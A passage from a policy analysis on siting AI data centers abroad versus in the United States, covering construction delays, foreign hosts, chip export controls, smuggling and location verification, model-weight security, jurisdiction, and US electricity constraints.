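*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, reaches a similar result with a much fuller financial model. It estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW US data center more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 percent of its value. Doubling the center's electricity price would cost less than the delay. Losing the usual state tax breaks would cost about 60 percent as much as the delay, and moderate tariffs on servers about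 a third as much. Computing equipment is most of the expense and costs roughly the same everywhere, so cheap land and labor make little difference.

Energy Connects treats price as far more important. It calculates that a 500 MW campus would save $5.78 billion over 15 years by choosing the Gulf over Germany, and concludes that no tax regime or engineering could close such a gap. But 500 MW rents for about that much in a single year. The better reason to avoid Germany is that its projects take the longest, which is why Carnegie ranks it last.

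Companies also value a reliable date for getting power. Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis told Latitude Media that a US utility may promise a gigawatt by 2027, then two months later offer 100 MW in 2029 and the full gigawatt in 2042. AI labs can't commit about $50 billion per GW on those terms, and he says they have hired people to assess markets abroad. He concludes that the labs should build power plants, but a firm offer of electricity from a foreign government meets the same need.

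### How quickly the hosts can deliver

The table compares four possible hosts. The Norwegian dates come from OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway*, and the Saudi and French dates come from Epoch AI's database of large computing clusters. All the dates are plans or projections.

| Host | Main energy sources | Time to power | Main approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Hydropower | 230 MW site announced in 2025, with 100,000 chips due by the end of 2026 | Local zoning; grid capacity from the network company; a license for new high-voltage lines |
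| UAE | Gas, nuclear and solar | 200 MW about 18 months after land clearing began; 1 GW after about 31 months | Government and state-owned power companies |
| Saudi Arabia | Oil and gas, with some solar | First 300 MW of a 1.5 GW campus in 2028, three years after signing | Government and state-backed developers |
| France | Nuclear | 1 GW campus in 2028, three years after the announcement | Local building permit; environmental authorization; a grid connection agreement |

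Construction abroad isn't much faster than in the United States. OpenAI's campus in Abilene was to take about two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the United States and the UAE at the top of their ranking, largely because major projects move fastest there. If US projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. A company therefore has much more to gain by going abroad if it faces another year in a queue than if it already has a powered site in Texas.

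War abroad could also change the ranking. A delay of a year and a half would drop the UAE to fourth. Epoch's dates for Abu Dhabi rely on a satellite image from November 2025, and its explanation of them does not mention the war.

Supporters of Nordic sites add that cold air makes cooling cheaper (for example, the Washington Examiner's *Why the Nordics are emerging as the world’s AI infrastructure superpower*). The larger benefit of cold air is that it leaves more electricity for the chips. A site with a 1,200 MW connection can run 1,000 MW of computing equipment at a PUE of 1.2, or 1,091 MW if the cold climate lowers its PUE to 1.1. The extra 91 MW would rent for about $1 billion a year.

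Small grids can't take many such sites, though. Epoch expects AI data centers in the United States to need 20–30 GW by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 percent of average US power generation, but half of France's and 90 percent of Britain's. Foreign sites can shorten the wait for particular projects, but only China's grid could absorb the whole American buildout.

### When "lighter permitting" means a state that decides alone

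Critics object that some governments approve sites quickly because nobody else has a say, and in the Gulf that is largely true. The state controls the land and the power companies and often has a stake in the local partner, so a developer can settle in one negotiation what Project Jupiter's developers were still arguing over after a year of hearings and lawsuits. Gulf residents have no comparable way to force a hearing or demand a cleaner plant.

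The tenant takes on a risk too, because a government that can approve a project alone can also change the terms alone. Supporters reply that Gulf governments offer regulatory certainty and put their own money into the projects, which gives them a reason to keep their promises. That is a fair point as long as a government's interests match the tenant's, but it doesn't protect the neighbors.

But a country can be a good host without shutting out its residents. Finland and Canada, which would both overtake the United States after a one-year American delay, have elected governments, environmental reviews and independent courts. The objection is a reason to prefer hosts like these over the Gulf, but it is much weaker against foreign siting in general.

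### Which work can move

Distance matters little for most AI computing. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so they take about 50 milliseconds to cover the 10,000 kilometers from Texas to Tokyo. Epoch estimates that a leading model takes about ten seconds to write a 1,000-word answer, so a round trip of about 100 milliseconds adds only about 1 percent to the user's wait.

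An AI agent working on someone's files may exchange hundreds of messages with that person's computer. If each round trip takes a tenth of a second, 500 of them add 50 seconds, which hardly matters in a task that lasts an hour. Epoch gives fast video games and self-driving cars as exceptions. Live voice services are also sensitive to delay, because people notice even short pauses in conversation.

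Training is the easiest work to move because no user is waiting for a reply. SemiAnalysis pointed out in an older analysis that training a model takes weeks or months and needs little outside connection beyond a supply of training data. Batch jobs, such as processing a large archive of documents overnight, are similarly easy to move.

The largest training runs still need a large site, because companies find it simpler to keep all the chips in one place. Epoch expects the biggest training run around late 2027 to need computing capacity equivalent to about 2.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi should provide the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, and the full gigawatt about 2 million. The early phases of a foreign site are therefore better suited to smaller training runs and to serving users.

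The law can prevent a move abroad even when the network connection is good enough. European data protection rules restrict sending personal data outside the European Economic Area, which includes Norway but not the UAE. Governments may also insist on keeping defense or health records within their borders. For the same reason, a host country may want a domestic data center for its own agencies, even if a foreign one would be cheaper.

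### What still has to travel

A host country with spare electricity still has to import most of what makes a data center valuable. Epoch AI estimates that 1 GW of data center capacity costs $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The most advanced chips generally need a US export license, so a site can have power and finished buildings and still be waiting for US approval.

Electricians and builders may have to come from abroad as well. About 3,000 workers were on the Abilene site in July 2025, and a small country may not have that many free. The site also needs fiber links, preferably by several routes, so that one damaged undersea cable can't cut it off.

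The company must also send its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. This is technically easy. A model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each is about one terabyte, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can carry in 80 seconds. But anyone who copies the file can run the model, so the company has to trust the foreign site's security.

### What each side gets from a deal

In most of these deals, a local company owns all or part of the site, the state helps secure its power, and an American company operates the data center or rents its capacity. The host may invest in data centers in the United States in return for access to American technology, and it usually gets some computing capacity or AI services for its own people.

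In May 2025, OpenAI turned this into a standard offer called OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI (2025) proposed to help governments build data centers in their own countries, provide a version of ChatGPT suited to local needs, and raise a fund for local start-ups. Partner countries would also invest in expanding Stargate. The company aimed for ten projects in the first phase and said it would coordinate with the US government. OpenAI and the partner countries would both pay, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Launches Global Initiative to Spread 'Democratic AI' Infrastructure*.

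The terms vary by project. At Narvik in Norway, the industrial group Aker and the neocloud Nscale planned to own the site equally, with OpenAI as an early customer, though the tenant has since changed. Norwegian start-ups and researchers were to have priority access, and users elsewhere in northern Europe could use the remaining capacity. The announcement did not mention any Norwegian investment in the United States. In Abu Dhabi, the local technology company G42 is building the campus and will probably own the chips that OpenAI uses.

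OpenAI presents its offer as a way to spread "democratic AI", which it says includes preventing governments from using AI "to amass control". Its first partner was the UAE, a federation of hereditary monarchies. The company's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told a forum held by Fortune (2025) that "infrastructure is destiny" and that the program would help countries shape their own future in AI. That is a reason for a government to want a data center, but it doesn't explain how OpenAI would stop an undemocratic government from misusing it.

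The host's benefits are also less certain than the announcements suggest. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which accompanies a scenario about Europe's future in AI, argues that foreigners will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of the world's computing capacity. But many of these sites would be foreign-owned or serve foreign tenants. Liu and Turobov's *AI supply chain country report* (2026) points out that a government does not necessarily control an activity just because it takes place on its territory. The World Bank describes computing as "highly tradable across borders", so a country may also be able to rent what it needs without hosting the data centers.

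### The US export program and the Chinese alternative

The US government has its own template, which President Trump ordered in 2025 to promote American AI abroad and reduce dependence on rivals' systems. The US Department of Commerce's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to offer complete packages of hardware, data services, AI models, security and applications. An American company must lead each group, and US content should normally make up at least 51 percent of the hardware's value. Companies controlled by a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China, may not join.

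Commerce received 78 applications and chose 33 groups in November 2026. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, with "SI" standing for "Super Intelligence". IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) lists Microsoft among the 19 companies leading the groups. US officials will present the packages to foreign buyers, and the groups get faster reviews of export licenses and priority referrals for federal financing, but no guarantee of a license or a contract. Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026) reports that a second route, open since November 30, lets companies apply for a single deal without offering the whole package.

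The AI Exports Program would suit a foreign government that wants to buy American AI better than it would suit an American lab looking for electricity. Applicants may describe their energy arrangements but don't have to. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the program could become "a vehicle for green-lighting deals industry would pursue anyway".

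US officials justify the AI export program as a contest with China. David Fogel of the Commerce Department called it "a race America has to win", according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). But China has few advanced chips to sell. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that share could fall to around 1 percent by 2028. A country that wants a gigawatt of AI capacity in the next two years can't realistically get it from Huawei.

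The argument is stronger over the long term, because a host that builds its data centers and trains its engineers around one supplier's equipment will find it expensive to switch. Chinese AI models are much easier to obtain than Chinese chips, because anyone can download those with public weights. The US program excludes these models from its packages, but a foreign buyer could still run them on American chips.

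### How much capacity is already abroad

Most AI computing capacity is still in the United States. According to Epoch's analysis of customs records and Chinese production, 72 percent of the capacity added since 2022 has gone there, about 10 percent to China, and roughly 18 percent to all other countries. The US share of new capacity has been rising and reached 78 percent in the first half of 2026, as 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news article on Epoch's data.

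These shares count chips by location, regardless of who owns them. Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, some of it abroad. Europe hosts very little capacity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues find that all its major publicly reported AI data centers together appear to have less computing power than the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana.

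Even the largest foreign projects would change these shares only slightly. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the more than 60 large sites on Epoch's July 2026 list had a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27 percent of the world's deployed total, which implies a total of around 44 million. At its full gigawatt, Stargate UAE would equal about 5 percent of that total, and a smaller share of the world's capacity in 2028, when Epoch expects the site to be complete.

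## The case for keeping advanced computing at home, and the conditions offered instead

People who want advanced computing kept in the United States or close allies mostly accept that a few foreign sites would barely change America's share of the world's chips. They worry about what the wrong people could do with one large site. At its full gigawatt, Stargate UAE would have about four-fifths of the computing capacity that Epoch expects the biggest training run of late 2027 to need.

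Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) makes the industrial case. It estimated that the US AI sector would need at least 50 GW of electric capacity by 2028. Anthropic expected a single training run to use a 2 GW data center in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. It expected the leading companies to need a combined 20–25 GW for training alone. China had added more than 400 GW of generating capacity in the previous year, while the United States had added several dozen. Anthropic warned that America could "offshore the requisite infrastructure", along with the jobs, and let other countries lead.

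Anthropic proposed building faster at home. Developers would lease federal land, which avoids state and local zoning, and the government would shorten environmental reviews and could order utilities to connect projects that matter for national security. Anthropic buys a great deal of electricity and would benefit from all of these measures. It estimated that a gigawatt site needed its approvals by 2026 to run in 2028, so any project still in a queue has probably missed that date.

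Members of Congress and security researchers fear that smugglers could move the chips to China, or that a foreign data center could rent them to companies barred from buying them. They also worry that a spy could copy a model's weights, that the host government could use the site as leverage, and that every chip sent abroad is one that an American site doesn't get. Supporters of foreign sites generally admit these risks and propose conditions to control them.

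### From ranking countries to checking customers

The main tool is the export license, to which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can attach conditions. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, for example, lets some chips go to China, but shipments of a product there may not exceed half of what the maker ships to US customers, and the recipient must screen its own customers to keep out unauthorized remote users.

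The Gulf came under these controls in 2023. That August, Nvidia disclosed that the United States had extended its restrictions to some Middle Eastern countries, and The Japan Times (2023) noted that the risk there was not immediately clear.

In January 2025, shortly before the Biden administration left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) announced worldwide controls on advanced chips and on the weights of some closed models. The AI Diffusion Rule, as it is known, sorted countries into three groups. Norway was one of 18 close allies that could buy chips without a cap, while China and other adversaries could buy almost none.

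The UAE was in the middle group with most of the world. Its ordinary allowance would have been about 50,000 H100s through 2027, a fifth of the computing capacity in the first 200 MW at Abu Dhabi. Approved operators could have had more if they could verify that the chips had stayed in the country. Orders of up to 1,700 chips were exempt, according to rebuilding.tech. American companies with the broadest approval had to keep at least half of their AI capacity in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-group country, the closest the US government has come to legally requiring them to build at home.

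Exporters were to start complying with most of the rule on May 15, 2025, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. That month, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Fortune (2025) had suggested in January that Trump might prefer to use licenses to bargain with "second-tier" countries, and he soon did so with the UAE.

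Reuters reported in May 2025 that the United States and the UAE had a preliminary understanding on up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centers in the UAE, though this split was a figure from a negotiation and shouldn't be treated as a rule in force. The UAE also promised to finance US data centers at least as large as its own. The licenses that followed covered far fewer chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements that it did not publish in detail. If a GB300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, that covers roughly a third of the first 200 MW. Microsoft had separate licenses for its own sites in the UAE.

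The UAE's position improved again on July 10, 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said it would remove the country from Country Groups D:3 and D:4, two lists that carry extra export restrictions. The removal may affect chip exports, because D:4 is one of three groups whose members need a license for chips, but the size of the effect depends on whether BIS kept separate chip conditions for the UAE.

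The present rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026, and formally ended the ranking of countries. It requires a license for chips going to any data center in the world that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It also requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt from this second requirement if the exporter reports the shipments.

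| Period | Chips for a site in Norway | Chips for a site in the UAE |
|---|---|---|
| From 2023 | No license | License required |
| January 2025 rule (never enforced) | No cap | National cap of about 50,000 H100s, with more for approved operators |
| From May 2025 | No license | Individual licenses, negotiated alongside investment |
| Since November 19, 2026 | License only if the site serves Chinese or other embargoed companies above a threshold | The same control on customers; other requirements depend on the UAE's new status |

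Congress may soon make some of this law. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that leaders of both chambers agreed in early December to attach three bills to the annual defense bill. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote use by Chinese companies, and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. The House text included all three by December 8. AIAIAI.FYI, citing Bloomberg, expected Congress to pass them within days (*House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026).

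### Smuggled chips

A smuggler typically sets up a company in a country that can buy the chips, orders servers for a data center there, and ships them on to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that this happens.

Nobody knows how many AI chips are smuggled into China. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that more than a million downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through gray markets since October 2022. That probably overstates smuggling, because Nvidia could legally sell downgraded models to China for much of that time. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

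Chips are hard to smuggle out of a gigawatt campus. Nvidia's recent racks hold 72 chips, weigh more than a ton and need liquid cooling, and an inspector can count them. Smugglers can get chips much more easily from small resellers and neoclouds, so smuggling is a better argument for monitoring those buyers than for refusing a site like Stargate UAE.

The proposed remedy for smuggling is to make the chip prove where it is. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the usual method. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal, the chip replies with a signed proof of its identity, and the server times the round trip. Nothing travels faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

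300,000 km per second × 0.010 seconds ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

If a chip responds to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, it can't be in mainland China. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research indicating that fewer than 500 such servers could give good accuracy worldwide. It also cites a former Intel engineer who thinks Nvidia could add location verification with a modest software update.

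Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026 that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its own existing tool, Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool monitors more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also keep visiting customers' sites. Even if each of those chips is equivalent to four H100s, they make up less than 1 percent of the world's AI capacity. A reseller with a hub in Malaysia told Martin that he would adopt the tool if it helped his customers get approval, but he worried about "vilifying an entire region".

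Location checks can fail in several ways. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) gives an accuracy of about 20 miles at best, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not one warehouse from the next. Nvidia's tool relies on a signing feature that only its newer chips support, and the company has given no start date for the requirement. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access may be able to extract the secret key that identifies a chip. A computer in Malaysia could then use the key to respond to location checks in place of a chip in Shenzhen. They propose identifying each chip by small differences in its hardware, a method that has so far worked only in small tests.

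Critics in Tech Policy Press argue that mandatory tracking doesn't fit how companies build, deploy and move chips. Nvidia has objected to anything that could disable a chip remotely and has said its products "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). Supporters reply that they are not asking for a kill switch. According to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the bill's text says it may not be read as requiring one. The group adds that a company could use periodic inspections instead of software, which would suit sites with no outside network connection.

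### Chips that stay put but serve someone else

A Chinese company doesn't need to smuggle chips if it can rent them. For example, engineers in Beijing can train a model over the internet on servers in Malaysia that have a valid license and an accurate location check. Until November 2026 this was largely legal, or at least the industry treated it that way. BIS now asserts that some earlier deployments were illegal. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), calls that claim contestable.

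The November rule applies once a data center supplies embargoed companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = about 760 H100s

The allowance amounts to 0.3 percent of the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi, so any large site that wants Chinese customers will need a license. But the allowance isn't trivial, because 760 H100s could supply in five months the roughly 2.8 million chip-hours that the Chinese company DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model in 2024.

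A data center that imports chips for local customers also needs a license once it starts renting them to a Chinese firm. Data centers already serving such firms have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or face restrictions on future purchases. Companies that run shopping recommendations or social media feeds on the chips are exempt.

BIS relies on data centers to check their own customers, including who ultimately owns those customers. A neocloud that ignores warning signs takes a risk, because "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. It could lose its supply of new chips, and BIS has threatened whole countries with import restrictions if they tolerate evasion. These threats work best on companies that need to keep buying new chips.

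Customer checks are the weakest of the conditions. CSIS reports allegations that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, the world's leading chip manufacturer, which has far more to lose than a small neocloud. A customer could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated data centers, for a total of 7,000, without passing the threshold at any of them. The rule combines capacity only across data centers that work as a single network. Location checks don't help because they don't show who is using a chip.

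The rule's legal basis is also uncertain enough that Nvidia has asked Congress to authorize it in statute. Export law covers the movement and use of goods, which does not clearly include renting out computing time across a border. The AI Overwatch Act would remove much of the doubt.

### Stolen models

Hackers can steal a model's weights from a data center in Texas or in Abu Dhabi. At a foreign site, another government can also put legal or personal pressure on the staff, and its agents may be able to get into the building.

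The usual answer to security concerns about foreign sites is to have an American company operate them. The company can run the computers with its own vetted staff, keep the encryption keys in another country, and use chips that decrypt the weights only inside protected hardware. It can also restrict outgoing traffic. Copying a terabyte of weights takes 80 seconds at 100 gigabits a second but more than nine days at 10 megabits a second, which gives guards time to notice. This limit suits a training site, which sends out little data, better than a site serving millions of users.

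It is unclear how well any of this would hold up against a determined government. A 2024 RAND study set out five levels of security for model weights and concluded that the highest, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, would probably require help from national security agencies. Someone who owns the building has months to work on the hardware, and Tee and Happel's warning about keys on a chip also applies here.

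The government has less control over model weights than it planned to have. The January 2025 rule would have required licenses to send some closed models abroad, but the November 2026 rule removed that requirement. An AI lab can now largely decide for itself whether a foreign site is secure enough, unless the terms of a chip license limit that choice. This gives the lab a conflict of interest, because using the foreign site saves it a year.

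### A host with leverage, and capacity lost at home

In a dispute, a host government could threaten to cut off the site's power, demand more of the chips for itself, or seize them all. An American operator can erase the model weights before leaving, but it can't restore the power.

The 7 percent limit in the January 2025 rule dealt with this directly, because a company that lost everything in one country would still have had at least 93 percent of its capacity. The limit would have been fairly simple to enforce, since companies would have had to report what they owned and where. BIS never enforced it, and none of the main provisions of the 2026 rule replaces it. A cap also doesn't limit which services depend on the site, so a company with 5 percent of its chips in one country could still run its whole Middle Eastern business on them.

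The United States also has leverage over the host, because it can cut off new chips, spare parts and software support. But these measures work slowly. Without a kill switch, which Nvidia opposes and the Chip Security Act would not require, a seized campus could keep running for years. The threat is much stronger before delivery, so it makes sense to license chips in batches and inspect the site before approving the next batch. G42's first license, for 35,000 chips rather than half a million, can work this way. No license condition protects a campus from an attack by a third country, and attackers have already hit data centers in the Gulf.

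How much domestic capacity the US loses by sending chips abroad depends on whether chips or power are scarce. If Nvidia can't make enough chips, each one sent to Abu Dhabi leaves one fewer for Texas. If American sites lack the power to run more chips, sending some abroad reduces domestic capacity little, because they would otherwise sit in storage. The US share of new capacity has been rising, so there is no sign yet of a large move abroad.

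Two conditions address this risk. The first is priority for American buyers. Nvidia says it supports "first and best access" for customers in the United States and allied countries, but in 2025 it lobbied against adding the GAIN AI Act, which would have legally required priority for US buyers, to that year's defense bill. The second is matching investment, such as the UAE's promise to finance American data centers. This is hard to enforce because nobody can tell which of those data centers investors would have built anyway. Financing a data center also doesn't get it through the queue for a grid connection.

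### Whose law applies

US export law applies to a controlled chip wherever it goes. Morrison Foerster explains that the November rule covers resale, transfers within a country and changes of use, even by someone who had no part in the original sale. The rule still applies when a foreign manufacturer builds the chip into its own server.

The host country's law governs nearly everything else about a foreign site, including the building permit, the power contract, who may enter, and when the police may search the site or seize equipment. BIS inspectors have no police powers abroad and need the host's consent to visit. If a Norwegian court ordered the seizure of servers in Narvik, US law would still restrict who could receive the chips afterwards, but American officials could not stop the police from removing the servers.

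Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, a US court can order a provider under American jurisdiction to hand over data that it possesses or controls, even if the data is on a server abroad in a building that a foreign company owns. Such an order may achieve little if the provider only rents out machines and the customer holds the encryption keys.

A provider can face contradictory legal obligations. European data protection law normally allows it to hand over personal data under a foreign court order only if an international agreement supports the order. The CLOUD Act has a special procedure for challenging American orders that conflict with foreign law, but it is available only where the other country has an agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. Elsewhere, the provider has to rely on the judge's willingness to defer to foreign law. European governments worried about American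 surveillance therefore gain less than they might expect from having a data center at home if an American company runs it.

A "data embassy" is an attempt to settle such conflicts in advance. Estonia keeps backup copies of its most important government records in a data center in Luxembourg. A 2017 agreement between the two countries gives the premises much the same protection as an embassy, so Luxembourg's police may not enter without Estonia's permission.

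In April 2025, Saudi Arabia proposed a law that would extend the idea to commercial computing. The draft describes three kinds of site. A foreign government could have a data center for its own use, under its own law. A company could run one under an agreement between the two governments. An ordinary provider could also host foreign customers' data under the customers' home law, with Saudi courts helping to enforce foreign orders.

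An agreement like this could protect American weights and customer data from a legal search, but it would do less to limit the host's leverage. Estonia's arrangement covers backups that Luxembourg has no reason to want, whereas a gigawatt campus contains equipment the host would like to keep and needs constant power from the host's plants. Breaking the treaty would damage a government's reputation, but there may be no court that could make it return the chips.

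### Would refusal push hosts toward China?

Supporters of foreign sites say that a country refused American chips will buy Chinese ones, leaving Washington with no say over the data centers, including their customers and security. For now, Huawei makes too few chips for many countries to do this at scale.

Refusing chips to the UAE, or threatening to, also seems to have pulled it closer to the United States. From 2023 on, the UAE needed licenses to buy American chips and had trouble getting them, but it did not build its AI industry on Huawei. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024, and the UAE kept negotiating until it got American chips. This is only one case, however, and China had little to sell at the time.

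The November rule may provide better evidence of whether refusing chips to countries pushes them toward China. Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil now need licenses for advanced chips, while the Philippines and Mexico generally don't. If refusal has that effect, Huawei's sales of AI chips should grow faster in the first group over the next few years, especially among buyers whose applications BIS has turned down. It would also help to know which models those buyers run, since Chinese models on American chips give China influence but don't weaken Washington's control over the hardware.

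If those buyers instead wait, or rent capacity from a neighbor, Washington has more room to be stricter. The comparison will be hard to interpret because BIS chose the five countries for their smuggling risk. A fall in Malaysia's imports could mean fewer data centers or fewer chips passing through to China.

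## How far electricity is what limits AI computing

The arguments over chip exports, on-site plants and grid rules all depend on how scarce electricity is, and people who follow the industry closely disagree about that. Some think electricity is the main limit on AI computing. Others think the United States has enough but can't get it to the data centers. Epoch AI treats power as a cost that companies can afford if they can afford the chips.

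### Chips with nowhere to plug in

The best-known evidence that power limits AI computing is Satya Nadella's remark in November 2025 that Microsoft was short of power more than chips. He said it had chips it couldn't plug in and lacked "warm shells", or finished buildings with electricity connected. But a warm shell also takes builders and cooling equipment, so the remark doesn't show whether the shortage came from a lack of power or from slow construction. It also describes one company at one time, and Microsoft has since signed for more than 5 GW of behind-the-meter capacity.

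CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, which uses data from around January 2025, calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing, ahead of even advanced chips. US nameplate generating capacity has grown by 172 GW since 2010, to 1,318 GW, but grid planners count only the share of a plant's capacity they can rely on when supply is tightest. PJM's ratings put that share at 95 percent for nuclear plants, 84 percent for coal, 78 percent for gas, 34 percent for onshore wind and 13 percent for solar. Because much of the growth was wind and solar replacing coal, reliable capacity has not grown since 2010 and may have fallen.

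SemiAnalysis built a forecast on the same idea. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026), in *US Grid Constraints*, calculated how much room each regional grid has for new customers:

headroom = reliable supply − peak demand − required reserves

They found that US headroom was close to zero in June 2026 and expect it to turn negative by 2027. New plants add only about 15 GW of reliable supply a year, a rate that should pass 20 GW by the end of the decade. They expect developers to add 21 GW of data centers in 2026 and 84 GW a year by 2030, with on-site plants powering well over half of the new data centers from 2028.

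The supply half of this forecast is more solid than the demand half. Any large gas plant that will open in 2027 is already under construction, and satellite images show too few of them to add even 10 GW of gas a year before 2028. The forecast's demand figure, 84 GW in one year, is more than the 74 GW that Berkeley Lab expects all US data centers to draw, on average, in 2030. Berkeley Lab's projection implies that data center demand will grow by only about 9 GW a year. In Osmonbekov's *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (2026), the consultant Rob Gramlich estimates that data centers account for about half of the growth in US demand. Total demand would then grow by around 17 GW a year, only slightly more than the new plants can supply, so the shortage would be mild rather than enormous, as it is in the first forecast. These figures are averages, and peak demand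 would grow somewhat faster.

### Electricity in the wrong place

Gillett argues in *Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) that America has a shortage of grid connections. In 2024, 42 percent of the capacity on the Texas grid sat unused half the time. Grid operators often have to run expensive local plants because the lines can't carry cheaper power from farther away. This congestion and other inefficiencies cost $11.5 billion nationally in 2023, 45 percent more than the year before.

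New power plants also wait years to connect to the grid. The median wait was less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. When one project drops out of the queue, the grid operator may have to redo its studies of the projects behind it. After one wind farm had started running, a restudy raised its bill for network upgrades from $33.5 million to $99 million. Gillett blames the first-come, first-served rule and proposes auctioning places in a faster queue, arguing that developers know better than officials whether their projects are likely to be built.

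Gillett and SemiAnalysis disagree less than they seem to, because Gillett mostly counts electricity over the whole year, while the headroom model counts capacity in the hours when supply is tightest.

There may soon be an energy shortage, though. Gillett also reports that ERCOT expects to fall short in the summer of 2028, as PJM's auctions already have. A faster connection queue would help only partly. According to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, about 57 GW of generation has passed PJM's studies, but since 2020 developers have abandoned some 24 GW of projects that already had signed connection agreements, mostly because of problems with permits, equipment or financing.

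### Paying to get around the grid

In Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025), the research group argues that power will delay the American build-out by months, not years. The chips in a leading data center cost about ten times as much as the electricity, so tripling the price of power would raise the combined bill by only 18 percent:

(10 + 3) ÷ (10 + 1) = 1.18

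Epoch also argued that there would be enough power to buy, assuming American AI would need 100 GW by 2030. GE Vernova and Siemens, two of the three largest turbine makers, plan to build more than 200 GW of gas turbines by then. Solar power could support another 40 GW of data centers, after a large discount for nights and clouds. Epoch also counted the 76 GW that Norris and colleagues think flexible data centers could free up.

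The turbine figure is weaker than it looks, as Epoch partly concedes. It covers the whole world, and American customers provide only 20–40 percent of the makers' revenue. If they get the same share of the turbines, that is 40–80 GW, of which planners would count about 80 percent as reliable:

200 GW × (0.2 to 0.4) × 0.8 = 32 to 64 GW

Utilities will want some of that for other customers. Epoch's total therefore depends heavily on flexible data centers, which PJM has not yet accommodated, or on equipment from other makers.

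Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that other makers, such as Bloom and the engine maker Wärtsilä, made the turbine shortage far easier to overcome than many had feared. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, said in a March 2026 interview that scaling power in the United States would not be a problem. This is consistent with his firm's view that the grid is full, because the firm also thinks the largest buyers can bypass it.

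In July, Ostrovsky (2026) updated Epoch's argument in *What you need to know about AI energy use* and was a little more cautious, writing that US generation will "probably" keep up with data centers but that utilities could still fall behind and cause shortages.

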